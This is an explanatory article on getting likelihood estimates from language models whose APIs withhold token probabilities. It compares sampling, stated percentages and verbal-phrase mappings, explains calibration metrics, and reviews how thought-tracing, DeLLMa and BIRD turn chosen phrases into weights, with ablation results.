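# Asking language models for likelihoods in words when token probabilities are unavailable

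## What token probabilities are, and what is left when they are withheld

At each step in writing, a large language model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Researchers have long read those probabilities directly to see how strongly a model favours one answer over another. They cannot do this with many commercial models. A closed API, which is a paid interface to a model whose weights (its learned numerical parameters) are private, may return text without the probabilities.

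A researcher who still needs a number has to get it from the model's text. The researcher can ask the model for a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. A third method is to have the model choose from a fixed list of phrases, running from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and look up the number for that phrase in a table. The phrase method uses few resources and works with any model that can follow an instruction. But the number depends partly on the researcher's choice of table, and judging how useful it is requires some knowledge of the token probabilities it replaces.

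### From tokens to a score

Models predict text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived set of worked examples for developers, includes a prompt for gpt-4o-mini to classify a newspaper headline as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. For a headline about a tennis champion making a debut with a symphony orchestra, the model gave the token "Art" a probability of 97.23% and the token "Sports" 1.39%. The API reports these probabilities as natural logarithms, −0.028 and −4.278. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and the further it is below 0, the less likely the token.

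Logarithms make it easy to score longer text. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + log P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.5 after "The kettle", and "hot" a probability of 0.2 after "The kettle is". The continuation "is hot" then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and its log-probability is −0.69 + (−1.61) = −2.30. Each further token can only lower the sum, so long sentences tend to score worse than short ones. To correct for this, developers often use the average log-probability per token.

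For a multiple-choice question, researchers usually score only the letter of the answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with 1,498 opinion-poll questions and nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They took the log-probability of each answer letter as the next token, converted these to probabilities, and normalised them by dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 1.

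Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.06 to letters A to D, and 0.05 to letter E, the option to refuse. The remaining 0.05 is on tokens that are not answers, which the method ignores. A to D add up to 0.90, so their normalised shares are 0.50, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.07. Santurkar and colleagues calculated refusals separately, as a share of the total for all five letters, which here is 0.05 divided by 0.95. One call to the model therefore gives a distribution of opinion, whereas the text alone would have shown only "A".

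Letters are convenient because each is normally a single token, whereas the probability of a whole word can be spread over several tokens. In OpenAI's headline example, the two most likely tokens for one article both print as "Technology", and for another article the second most likely token is the fragment "Polit". Anyone who wants the total probability of "Politics" has to decide which tokens to count.

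### Which interfaces still return them

By late 2026, access to token probabilities depended mainly on whether the model was a reasoning model. Reasoning models write intermediate text, usually hidden from the user, before they answer.

The 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists log-probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra does not support. For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request whose reasoning effort is not set to `none`. GPT-6.1 Sol has no `none` setting, so the rule excludes it altogether. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, which implies that they return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which were released on 17 November, does not mention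 log-probabilities.

| Model or interface | Token log-probabilities | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Always reasons; fixed sampling settings |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Always reasons |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | By implication, yes | Only with reasoning effort `none` |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible layer | No | The layer ignores the request and reports no error |
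| Gemini 3.X | No | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, by a user's report | Up to 20 tokens per position |

Where OpenAI does return token probabilities, a developer using its Responses API can request them through an option described in OpenAI's *Create a model response*. The reply covers the tokens the model wrote and a limited number of the most likely alternatives at each position. The limit was 5 in 2023 and is 20 according to the reference page for OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*. But in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, users who tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 got the log-probability of the chosen token but a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives. One of them later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

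Google introduced log probabilities (logprobs) on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 with *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a tutorial built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. LangChain, which makes software for building on such models, gives a range of 1 to 20 tokens for Google's models. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed with a message that the model did not support the feature.

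Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API call Claude models. The layer ignores both log-probability parameters, so a program that sends them gets an ordinary reply without log probabilities.

None of these notices gives a reason. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the loss was a bug or a decision. The reply said only that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

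Interfaces that still return token probabilities give them only for tokens the model generates, not for a sentence the user supplies. A researcher who wants the log-probability of an exact statement therefore generally needs a model with public weights.

### How the loss changed research

The break occurs within single studies. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arguments of the form "robins have property P, therefore all birds have property P". The first experiment used 792 pairs of arguments. People and models rated which argument in a pair was stronger, on a six-step scale from "A is much stronger" to "B is much stronger".

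GPT-3.5's interface returned token probabilities, so Han and colleagues multiplied each step's position on the scale by the probability of its letter and added the results. If the model put 0.6 on the first step and 0.4 on the sixth, the pair scored 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.0. GPT-4's interface returned only text. They asked GPT-4 once per pair for each wording of the prompt and recorded the letter it chose. They acknowledge that this difference gave GPT-3.5 an advantage in precision.

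Although GPT-4 was measured more coarsely, it matched human judgements far better than GPT-3.5, whose ratings bunched at the two ends of the scale and often followed the order in which the arguments appeared. The main statistical test needed only the direction of each preference, which a single-letter answer provides. Finer questions, such as how strongly GPT-4 preferred one argument, were harder to answer. Because the two models were measured differently, the comparison between them also reflected the difference in method.

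Cost also limited how many prompts Han and colleagues could test. They had built 288 possible prompts for GPT-4, but running them all on 792 pairs would have taken 228,096 calls, so they tried only a handful.

If an interface returns only the few most likely tokens, an answer missing from the list still has some probability, which the researcher has to bound. The missing token cannot be more likely than the last token on the list, and its probability cannot exceed what the listed tokens leave over. In OpenAI's headline example, "Art" and "Sports" together leave about 1.4%, so "Politics" and "Technology" share at most that much. Normalised over the four categories, the probability of "Art" must lie between 97.2% and 98.6%, which is narrow enough for most purposes.

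The bound is looser when the model is less certain. In another of OpenAI's examples, gpt-4o-mini completes the sentence "My least favorite TV show is". The three listed tokens have probabilities of 61.94%, 17.75% and 5.08%, which leaves about 15% for all other tokens. Any single unlisted token could have a probability anywhere from almost zero to 5.08%.

### Three different questions

A score built from token log-probabilities measures how probable a string is as a continuation of a given prompt, but researchers mostly want to know how probable an event or a claim is, or how likely the model's own answer is to be right.

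A string can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its truth. In another invented example, where each word and comma counts as one token, a model gives "mammals" a probability of 0.4 after "Whales are" and "fish" 0.05. The sentence "Whales are, zoologically, mammals" makes the same true claim as "Whales are mammals", but after "Whales are" it needs a comma (0.01), "zoologically" (0.0001), another comma (0.5) and "mammals" (0.5). The product is 0.00000025, and nearly all of the reduction comes from the unusual adverb and the comma before it. The false ending, "fish", is 200,000 times more probable. Averaging the natural log probabilities per token narrows the gap, but the false sentence still scores higher, at −3.0 against −3.8.

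Answer letters remove most of this problem, since the competing strings are "A" and "B" and the wording of the claims is in the prompt. But a model may favour a letter or a position. In earlier work, Han and colleagues presented each pair of arguments to GPT-3.5 in both orders, and the model seemed to share several human patterns of reasoning. In the 2023 experiment, which lacked that control, most of those patterns disappeared. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answer options shuffled because of this possible bias.

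A model can also give a high probability to a wrong answer. OpenAI gave a model an encyclopaedia article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article held enough information to answer certain questions in full. OpenAI had listed one question, about the concepts Lovelace built with Charles Babbage, as not fully covered by the article, but the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI says that such confidence measures "certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct".

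The other two questions are easy to confuse because they sometimes mirror each other. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% should, if asked whether it will rain, answer "no" and give that answer a 70% chance of being right. They don't mirror each other for "What is the capital of Australia?", where only the model's knowledge is in doubt. A 30% forecast also differs from a yes-or-no answer in that one day's weather can't prove it right or wrong.

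### What the substitutes measure

Sampled frequency is the closest replacement for a token probability. The researcher runs the same prompt many times and calculates the share of runs that end in a given answer. This share estimates how often the model gives that answer, including the effect of any hidden reasoning. That is useful with reasoning models, because the log-probability of the final letter would reflect only the last step, after the reasoning had mostly determined the answer.

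Estimating a probability from repeated runs takes many calls. With *n* runs and a true share *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 70%, ten runs give an error of about 14 percentage points and a hundred runs about 5. Rare answers are easily missed. An answer with the 1.39% that "Sports" received would be missing from about a quarter of batches of one hundred. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one reply per call, so a hundred samples there take a hundred calls.

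Sampling also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so its sampled frequencies describe the model at whatever setting OpenAI has fixed. Even being able to choose the temperature may not help. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4's final ratings hardly varied at a temperature of 1, so they sampled each rating only once.

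Sampled frequency can be a badly misleading estimate of an event's probability. A model that puts the chance of rain at 30% may answer "no" to "Will it rain?" in every one of a hundred runs, which makes the frequency of "yes" 0%. This frequency measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and the model's verbal confidence can sometimes predict correctness better.

Asking the model to state a percentage is the only substitute that gets a fine-grained probability for an event from text in a single call. Depending on how the question is worded, the percentage may concern an event or the model's own answer. But the model generates this number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the model's internal probabilities or to how often the model is right.

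A verbal likelihood option is one phrase from a fixed list, and getting it from the model also takes one call. It can address the same questions as a stated percentage, but more coarsely, since a list of five phrases can produce at most five values. A table called the word-to-number mapping assigns a value to each phrase. Thought-tracing, a method for working out what people in a text believe, weights its competing hypotheses this way.

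A hybrid approach asks about likelihood in words but reads the answer from token probabilities. MuMA-ToM, a test of whether models can work out the goals and beliefs of people in household scenes, comes with a method that uses this approach to judge how likely an action is under a given hypothesis about a person. The prompt offers "A) Likely, B) Unlikely", and the method reads the probability of the letter A. This takes one call and gives a result anywhere between 0 and 1, without a table for converting phrases to numbers.

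The letter's probability is still the probability of a string, so the order and wording of the options can shift it. The researcher also has to decide whether to normalise, because some of the probability goes to other tokens. If A has 0.62 and B has 0.31, A's score is 0.62 without normalisation and 0.67 with it. P(True) works the same way for the third question. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". Both methods need an interface that returns token probabilities, so neither works with GPT-6 Astra.

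For a study of 1,000 statements, stated percentages, verbal options and the hybrid each require 1,000 calls, while sampled frequency with a hundred runs per statement requires 100,000.

### Scoring the scores

The same few measures are used to grade the numbers, whichever method produces them. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and gives a confidence for each answer. The confidence might come from phrases, with "very likely" standing for 0.9, "likely" for 0.7 and "unlikely" for 0.4.

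| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% should be right. Here only half of them are. The model's average confidence is 72%, but only 60% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident overall, although it is underconfident in its lowest-confidence group.

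Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the last column, weighting each by its share of the answers: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. A lower ECE means better calibration. Ten answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. A group of four answers can be 75% or 100% correct but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error.

The Brier score squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome for each answer, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and takes the mean. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten squared differences add up to 2.52, so the score is 0.252. Lower is again better, and this is a poor result, because a confidence of 0.5 on every answer would have scored 0.25.

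AUROC measures only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. A pair scores 1 point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. The points total 15, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

Some of these measures can improve while another gets worse. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.24, both better than before, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5 because its confidence would no longer help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

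With verbal options, if the model's ten phrases stay the same and only the mapping changes, to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.252 to 0.238. AUROC stays at 0.625 because it depends on the order of the phrases, not on the numbers assigned to them.

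## How a chosen phrase becomes a weight in a calculation

A program looks up the number for the chosen phrase, and each method uses that number differently. Thought-tracing uses it to help decide which guesses about a person to keep. DeLLMa, a method for making decisions, uses it to set how often a possible future comes up in a simulation. BIRD, a method for estimating probabilities, uses it as one of many examples for fitting a statistical model.

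### Weighting guesses about what a person believes

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, designed thought-tracing for texts where a reader has to work out what someone believes or wants. They borrowed its structure from sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that track something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses and revising them as evidence arrives. In thought-tracing, the guesses are sentences that a language model writes and evaluates.

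Suppose Priya puts milk in the fridge and leaves the kitchen, and her brother moves the milk to the table while she is away. The program separates the sentences that describe Priya's actions from the rest, and the model lists what she would have perceived at each point. The model then writes four hypotheses about what she believes, each with a weight of 1/4. As the story goes on, the model revises all four hypotheses to fit what has happened so far.

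The weights change when Priya acts, for example when she comes back and opens the fridge. The model rates how likely this action would be under each of the four hypotheses, picking one of six options that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program turns each chosen option into a score and normalises the four scores. Kim and colleagues give these labels for the two end options but do not report the score for any of the six, so the scores below are illustrative.

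| Hypothesis: Priya believes that | Option chosen | Illustrative score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the milk is in the fridge | very likely | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| the milk is on the table | very unlikely | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| the milk is in her bag | very unlikely | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| there is no milk left | very unlikely | 0.1 | 0.083 |

Finally, the model writes a summary of the four hypotheses from a prompt that includes their weights. The program inserts each summary into the story at the point it refers to. A model then reads the summaries along with the original text to answer a question about Priya, so the weights affect the answer only through the summaries.

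In ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, each new weight is the old weight multiplied by the likelihood of the new observation, so evidence accumulates. The formula in thought-tracing uses only the likelihood of the latest action. Suppose the first of four hypotheses scores 0.9 on one action and the other three score 0.4 each, which gives the first a weight of 0.43. If the next action is equally likely under all four, every weight returns to 0.25, whereas multiplication would have kept the first at 0.43. Earlier evidence can still affect the wording of the hypotheses, because the model considers the whole story when it revises them.

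A full calculation would also correct for how readily the model proposes each hypothesis. Kim and colleagues left out the full weights for simplicity, because these require log-probabilities that most APIs do not provide.

### When the program drops a hypothesis

Over time, one hypothesis may take most of the weight while the others contribute almost nothing. Sequential Monte Carlo handles this by resampling, which replaces weak hypotheses with copies of strong ones. To decide when to do so, the program calculates the effective sample size, a measure of how many hypotheses are really sharing the weight:

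effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

Four equal weights give 4, and a single hypothesis with all the weight gives 1. Thought-tracing resamples when the result is below 2.

For Priya, the squared weights add up to 0.583, so the effective sample size is 1.71 and the program resamples. It draws four new hypotheses from the old ones in proportion to their weights, and can draw the same one more than once. On average, three of the four will be copies of the fridge hypothesis. All four will be copies of it 32% of the time, and each rival has a 29% chance of being drawn at least once. If the texts in the new set share too many words, the model paraphrases the hypotheses.

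Suppose the table gives "very unlikely" a score of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the model chooses exactly the same phrases. The top hypothesis then has a weight of 0.6 and the other three have 0.133 each. The effective sample size rises to 2.42, so all four hypotheses go on to the next step. With a top score of 0.9 and three equal rivals, this happens when each rival scores above about 0.14.

A score of 0.2 would contradict the label "below 10%", but the model can produce the same effect by choosing different phrases. If "unlikely" scores 0.2 and the model raises two of the three low ratings to "unlikely", the scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the effective sample size is 2.18. Kim and colleagues had the model take its most probable token at every step. A model that slightly preferred "unlikely" to "very unlikely" would therefore give the same rating as one that strongly preferred it, and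 a small change in the prompt could change that rating.

If two of the four hypotheses tie for the highest score, the effective sample size can't fall below 2. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, for example, give exactly 2. With only six options to choose from, ties for first place should be common, and each one prevents resampling at that step. Exact ties between log-probability scores are rare, so a program that used those scores would resample more often.

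### How much one observation can prove

On a scale from 0.9 to 0.1, one action can favor one hypothesis over another by at most 9 to 1, even if the action would be almost impossible under one of them. This limit comes entirely from the scores in the table. Lowering the bottom score to 0.05 would raise the limit to 18 to 1, and lowering it to zero would remove it. However, a hypothesis with a score of zero cannot be drawn when the program resamples, so a single choice of "very unlikely" could eliminate it for good.

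Log-probabilities have no such ceiling. If the sentence "Priya opens the fridge" has a natural log-probability of −20 under one hypothesis and −30 under another, the gap of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1. If three other hypotheses are at −30, the first gets a weight of 0.9999, and resampling will almost certainly produce four copies of it. A program that multiplied phrase weights from step to step would need five observations at 9 to 1 to reach such odds. Thought-tracing doesn't multiply them, so its weights never differ by more than 9 to 1 on this scale.

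A 20-token description of an action produces a gap of 10 with an average difference of only 0.5 per token, which means that each token is, on average, about 40% less likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Longer descriptions tend to produce larger gaps even if the actions are no more revealing. A researcher could use the average log-probability per token instead, but the odds would then shrink from 22,000 to 1 to 1.65 to 1, well below what the phrases allow. So a researcher who uses log-probabilities also has to choose a scale.

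The cap keeps one misleading score from eliminating the correct hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis that mentions the fridge may make the word "fridge" more probable in the next sentence because the word has already appeared, and a large gap in scores could reflect this repetition more than Priya's beliefs. But the cap also limits the effect of conclusive evidence. If Priya says there is no milk left, the hypothesis that she believes the milk is on the table should lose nearly all its weight, but on this scale it keeps at least a ninth of the leader's weight.

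Earlier work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took the likelihood of an action from log-probabilities. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible but report that the six options gave "better performance and stability". They give this comparison one sentence, without a table of results or the names of the models and tests. The cap on evidence might explain the greater stability, but they don't test that. Two of the four models they used with thought-tracing, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, have public weights, so other researchers could run the comparison.

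### Phrases as forecasts

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses phrases to forecast, whereas thought-tracing uses them to judge something that has already happened. In one of the paper's two tests, a farmer in California must choose which fruit to plant on ten acres. The model reads a summary of a September 2021 report from the US Department of Agriculture, along with current prices and yields. It then forecasts the factors that could affect the decision, such as the climate, supply chains, and the price and yield of each fruit.

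For each factor, the prompt asks for the three most likely values and a phrase for each, chosen from "very likely", "likely", "somewhat likely", "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Liu and colleagues convert the phrases to numbers using a table they call a dictionary, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives those numbers. The phrases below come from GPT-4's answer about the climate, and the scores are illustrative.

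| Climate next season | Phrase chosen by GPT-4 | Illustrative score | Normalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued drought | very likely | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Mild improvement | somewhat likely | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Significant improvement | unlikely | 0.25 | 0.14 |

DeLLMa normalises the scores within each factor. The three scores here add up to 1.75, so "very likely" becomes a 51% chance. GPT-4 rated moderate supply-chain disruption "likely", minor disruption "somewhat likely" and severe disruption "somewhat unlikely". If those phrases score 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, moderate disruption has a probability of 0.43. The probability of a complete scenario is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so drought together with moderate disruption has a probability of 0.51 × 0.43, or 0.22.

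Multiplying in this way assumes that the factors are independent. Liu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the computation simple. The prompt for all seven fruits has 16 factors with three values each, so 48 phrases are enough to give a probability to each of about 43 million scenarios. The assumption is clearly wrong for some of the factors. A poor avocado harvest usually raises avocado prices, but DeLLMa draws the changes in yield and price separately, and one of the paper's sample scenarios has avocado yields and prices both falling.

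The program draws a sample of scenarios according to these probabilities and pairs each one with each possible crop. The language model ranks the pairs by how good they would be for the farmer, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into scores, gives each pair a utility. DeLLMa averages the utilities for each crop and recommends the crop with the highest average. The chosen phrase therefore affects the recommendation mainly by changing how often each scenario appears in the sample.

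To check the forecasts, Liu and colleagues looked up what had happened to the factors and recorded the answers by hand. Expected calibration error was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.142 for Claude 3 and 0.064 for Gemini 1.5, which they describe as reasonable. They also report the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to the value that occurred. Lower scores are better, and they were 1.11 for GPT-4, 1.20 for Claude 3 and 1.09 for Gemini 1.5.

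The results on the second measure are much less encouraging. The prompt requires three values per factor, so a forecaster who knew nothing and gave each value a probability of one third would score ln 3, or 1.10. Gemini 1.5 scored barely better than that, GPT-4 slightly worse and Claude 3 clearly worse. Calibration error can still be low, because forecasts that stay close to one third can be well calibrated without showing which value to expect.

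### Phrases as training data

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relies less on any single phrase. It is based on the view that language models judge probabilities poorly when information is missing but can make rough judgements when a situation is fully described. BIRD therefore collects rough judgements of many complete situations and uses them to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several factors affect an outcome. The network supplies the probability when information is missing.

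One of their examples is whether to build a charging station for electric vehicles at a given site. The language model first lists relevant factors and their possible values. It then classifies each value as supporting the station, opposing it or neutral, which gives the value a starting probability of 75%, 25% or 50%. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities attached to the values that hold at a site, BIRD combines them as follows:

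P(build) = *p*₁*p*₂… / [*p*₁*p*₂… + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…]

Suppose there are only two factors, and a site's busy road and cheap land both support building. If each factor has a starting value of 0.75, the combined probability is 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.90. BIRD then describes the complete situation to the language model and asks it to choose one of seven phrases. The table Feng and colleagues published converts "very unlikely" to 0%, "unlikely" to 20%, "somewhat unlikely" to 40%, "neutral" to 50%, "somewhat likely" to 60%, "likely" to 80% and "very likely" to 100%.

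If the model chooses "likely", the target is 0.80, so the starting estimate of 0.90 is too high. Lowering both factor probabilities from 0.75 to about 0.67 gives 0.80. In practice, BIRD samples 128 complete situations for each decision and adjusts all the factor probabilities together to reduce the squared differences between its estimates and the 128 targets. It also penalises changes that make a factor value favour the opposite outcome from its original classification.

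The fitted network can produce probabilities that are not in the table. Suppose the description of a site mentions a busy road but not the price of land, and the fitted probability for expensive land is 0.33. The network gives 0.80 if the land is cheap and 0.50 if it is expensive. Because the description doesn't mention the price, BIRD treats the two as equally likely and averages them to get 0.65. The closest values a model could have given by choosing from the seven phrases are 0.60 and 0.80.

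This use of the numbers also makes extreme values less dangerous. In thought-tracing, a score of 0 would remove a hypothesis permanently, but in BIRD a target of 0% is only one of 128, and the others can outweigh it. Mistakes in individual phrases partly cancel out for the same reason, though a consistently too extreme table would still push the whole network towards extreme probabilities. Feng and colleagues set the values by hand and say that other researchers can change them.

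The resulting probabilities were tested on 350 pairs of conditions, with both conditions in each pair supporting the same outcome. People had judged which condition supported the outcome more strongly, or whether the two were equal. Each method had to reproduce those judgements by assigning a probability to each condition separately. Methods were scored by F1, which combines the share of cases of each kind that a method identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing scored 0.333.

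With Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD scored 0.588. The same model scored 0.303 when it stated a probability directly, and 0.269 when Feng and colleagues used the normalised token probability of its decision. Both direct methods did worse than guessing. But BIRD also uses a list of factors and a formula for combining them, so its lead can't be credited to the phrases alone.

### Replacing the phrases with simpler weights

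Kim and colleagues tested what the phrases contribute with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method and leaves the rest in place. They gave all hypotheses equal weights at every step and measured the change in score on three tests. ParaphrasedToMi has 600 questions about people's true and false beliefs in short stories. FANToM has 64 conversations that people join and leave, and a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. MMToM-QA has 200 questions about a person searching for an object in a home.

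| Model | ParaphrasedToMi | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.2 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.8 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 |

With equal weights, the losses range from 0 to 9 percentage points, and some amount to only a few cases. Gemini's 5.7-point loss on FANToM is equivalent to fewer than four conversations, and Llama's 2-point loss on MMToM-QA to four questions. Still, eight of the nine scores fell, and the other did not change.

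On ParaphrasedToMi, the weights account for a minor part of the improvement from thought-tracing. The full method raised GPT-4o's score by 16.5 points, from 59.5% to 76.0%. Making the weights equal lowered the score by 4.2 points. When Kim and colleagues kept the weights but removed the step that works out what the person perceived, the score fell by 16.2 points, almost the entire gain. Llama and Gemini also lost nearly all of their gains without that step.

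The pattern was different on MMToM-QA. Thought-tracing raised Gemini's score by only 4 points, from 50% to 54%, and using equal weights then lowered it by 9, to below its score without the method. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points with thought-tracing and lost 4 with equal weights. The pattern may differ because MMToM-QA requires the model to infer beliefs and goals from actions, which is what the weights are for, whereas many ParaphrasedToMi questions depend on who saw an object move. Even with the weights, thought-tracing lowered Llama's score from 47% to 44%.

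Equal weights also prevent resampling, because they always give an effective sample size of 4. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of weighting hypotheses in the summaries and dropping weak ones. It doesn't show whether six phrases are better than two, or whether a different table of numbers would have worked as well.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on the fruit problems. They kept the scenarios' possible values but made every value of a factor equally likely.

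| Model | With phrases | With equal probabilities | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (gpt4-1106-preview) | 60.0% | 58.3% | 72 and 70 |
| Claude 3 | 40.8% | 32.5% | 49 and 39 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 47.5% | 45.8% | 57 and 55 |

For GPT-4 and Gemini, using the phrases to weight scenarios added two correct answers out of 120, about the gain one would expect if their forecasts were hardly more informative than equal probabilities. Leaving out one randomly chosen factor lowered accuracy more than leaving out the phrases did, to 55.0% for GPT-4 and 42.5% for Gemini. The number of scenarios also made more difference than the phrases. The ablation used 16 per crop, and with 64, DeLLMa's accuracy with GPT-4 rose to 73.3%.

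Claude 3's result is harder to explain. Its forecasts were the worst on both measures, yet replacing them with equal probabilities cost it ten correct answers, the largest loss of any model. One possible explanation is chance. The 120 problems are all the ways of choosing two or more of the same seven fruits, and one year's prices and yields determine every correct answer. A single error in ranking two fruits can therefore affect many problems, so 120 answers provide much less evidence than 120 unrelated decisions would.

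The phrases may also influence DeLLMa because they appear again in the prompt that asks the model to rank scenarios. In one explanation, GPT-4 favoured a scenario partly because continued drought was "very likely". Liu and colleagues don't say whether they removed the phrases from this prompt when they made the probabilities equal. If they didn't, the model could still have used the phrases, and the test would understate their effect.

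In BIRD, Feng and colleagues made a stricter comparison by replacing the phrases with other simple rules that still use the model's knowledge. One rule keeps the starting probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%. Another uses the share of factors that support an outcome, and a third gives an outcome a probability of 1 only if every factor that isn't neutral supports it. The team compared accuracy on three sets of two-way decisions: TODAY (the order of events), PLASMA (planning) and Common2Sense (everyday knowledge).

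| Test | Model | Best of the three simple rules | Fitted to the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TODAY | Llama 2 70B | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| PLASMA | Llama 2 70B | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| Common2Sense | Llama 2 70B | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| TODAY | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.9% | 74.3% |
| PLASMA | Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Common2Sense | Llama 3.1 70B | 86.7% | 92.3% |

Fitting to the phrases gave the best result in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.5 points with Llama 2 and by 1.7 to 5.6 points with Llama 3.1. The gains over the starting probabilities alone were larger for Llama 3.1, at 5.6 to 8.8 points. But on the 350 pairs that people had judged, the phrases raised Llama 3.1's F1 only from 0.568 to 0.588. BIRD already had most of its large lead over direct questions on that test without the phrases.

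The models in all these ablations date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Kim and colleagues tested reasoning models only as alternatives to thought-tracing. On MMToM-QA, OpenAI's o1 scored 76.5% without thought-tracing, while GPT-4o scored 69.0% with thought-tracing and an instruction to reason step by step. On ParaphrasedToMi, GPT-4o with thought-tracing did better, scoring 76.0% compared with at most 73.0% for o1. They did not try adding the weighted hypotheses to o1.

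## Choosing the number for each phrase

Feng and colleagues set BIRD's numbers by hand, and the thought-tracing and DeLLMa papers omit most or all of theirs. Anyone who reuses these methods therefore needs their own mapping from words to numbers. The numbers can come from surveys of people, an even division of the scale, labels in the prompt, or a record of how often the model was right.

### Asking people

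Psychologists have collected numbers for such phrases for more than half a century. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, had 188 people give a probability for each of 41 words and phrases. The result was 0.79 for "quite likely" and 0.11 for "quite unlikely", which would be 0.21 if the two were symmetric. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, studied 18 expressions and also found that the positive phrase was closer to 0.5 than its negative, except in phrases with the word "chance".

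A researcher therefore can't fill in the lower half of a table by subtracting the upper half from 1. But the survey values can give consistent answers probabilities that don't add up to 1. If a model rates rain "quite likely" and a dry day "quite unlikely", for example, the table's probabilities for the two answers add up to 0.90.

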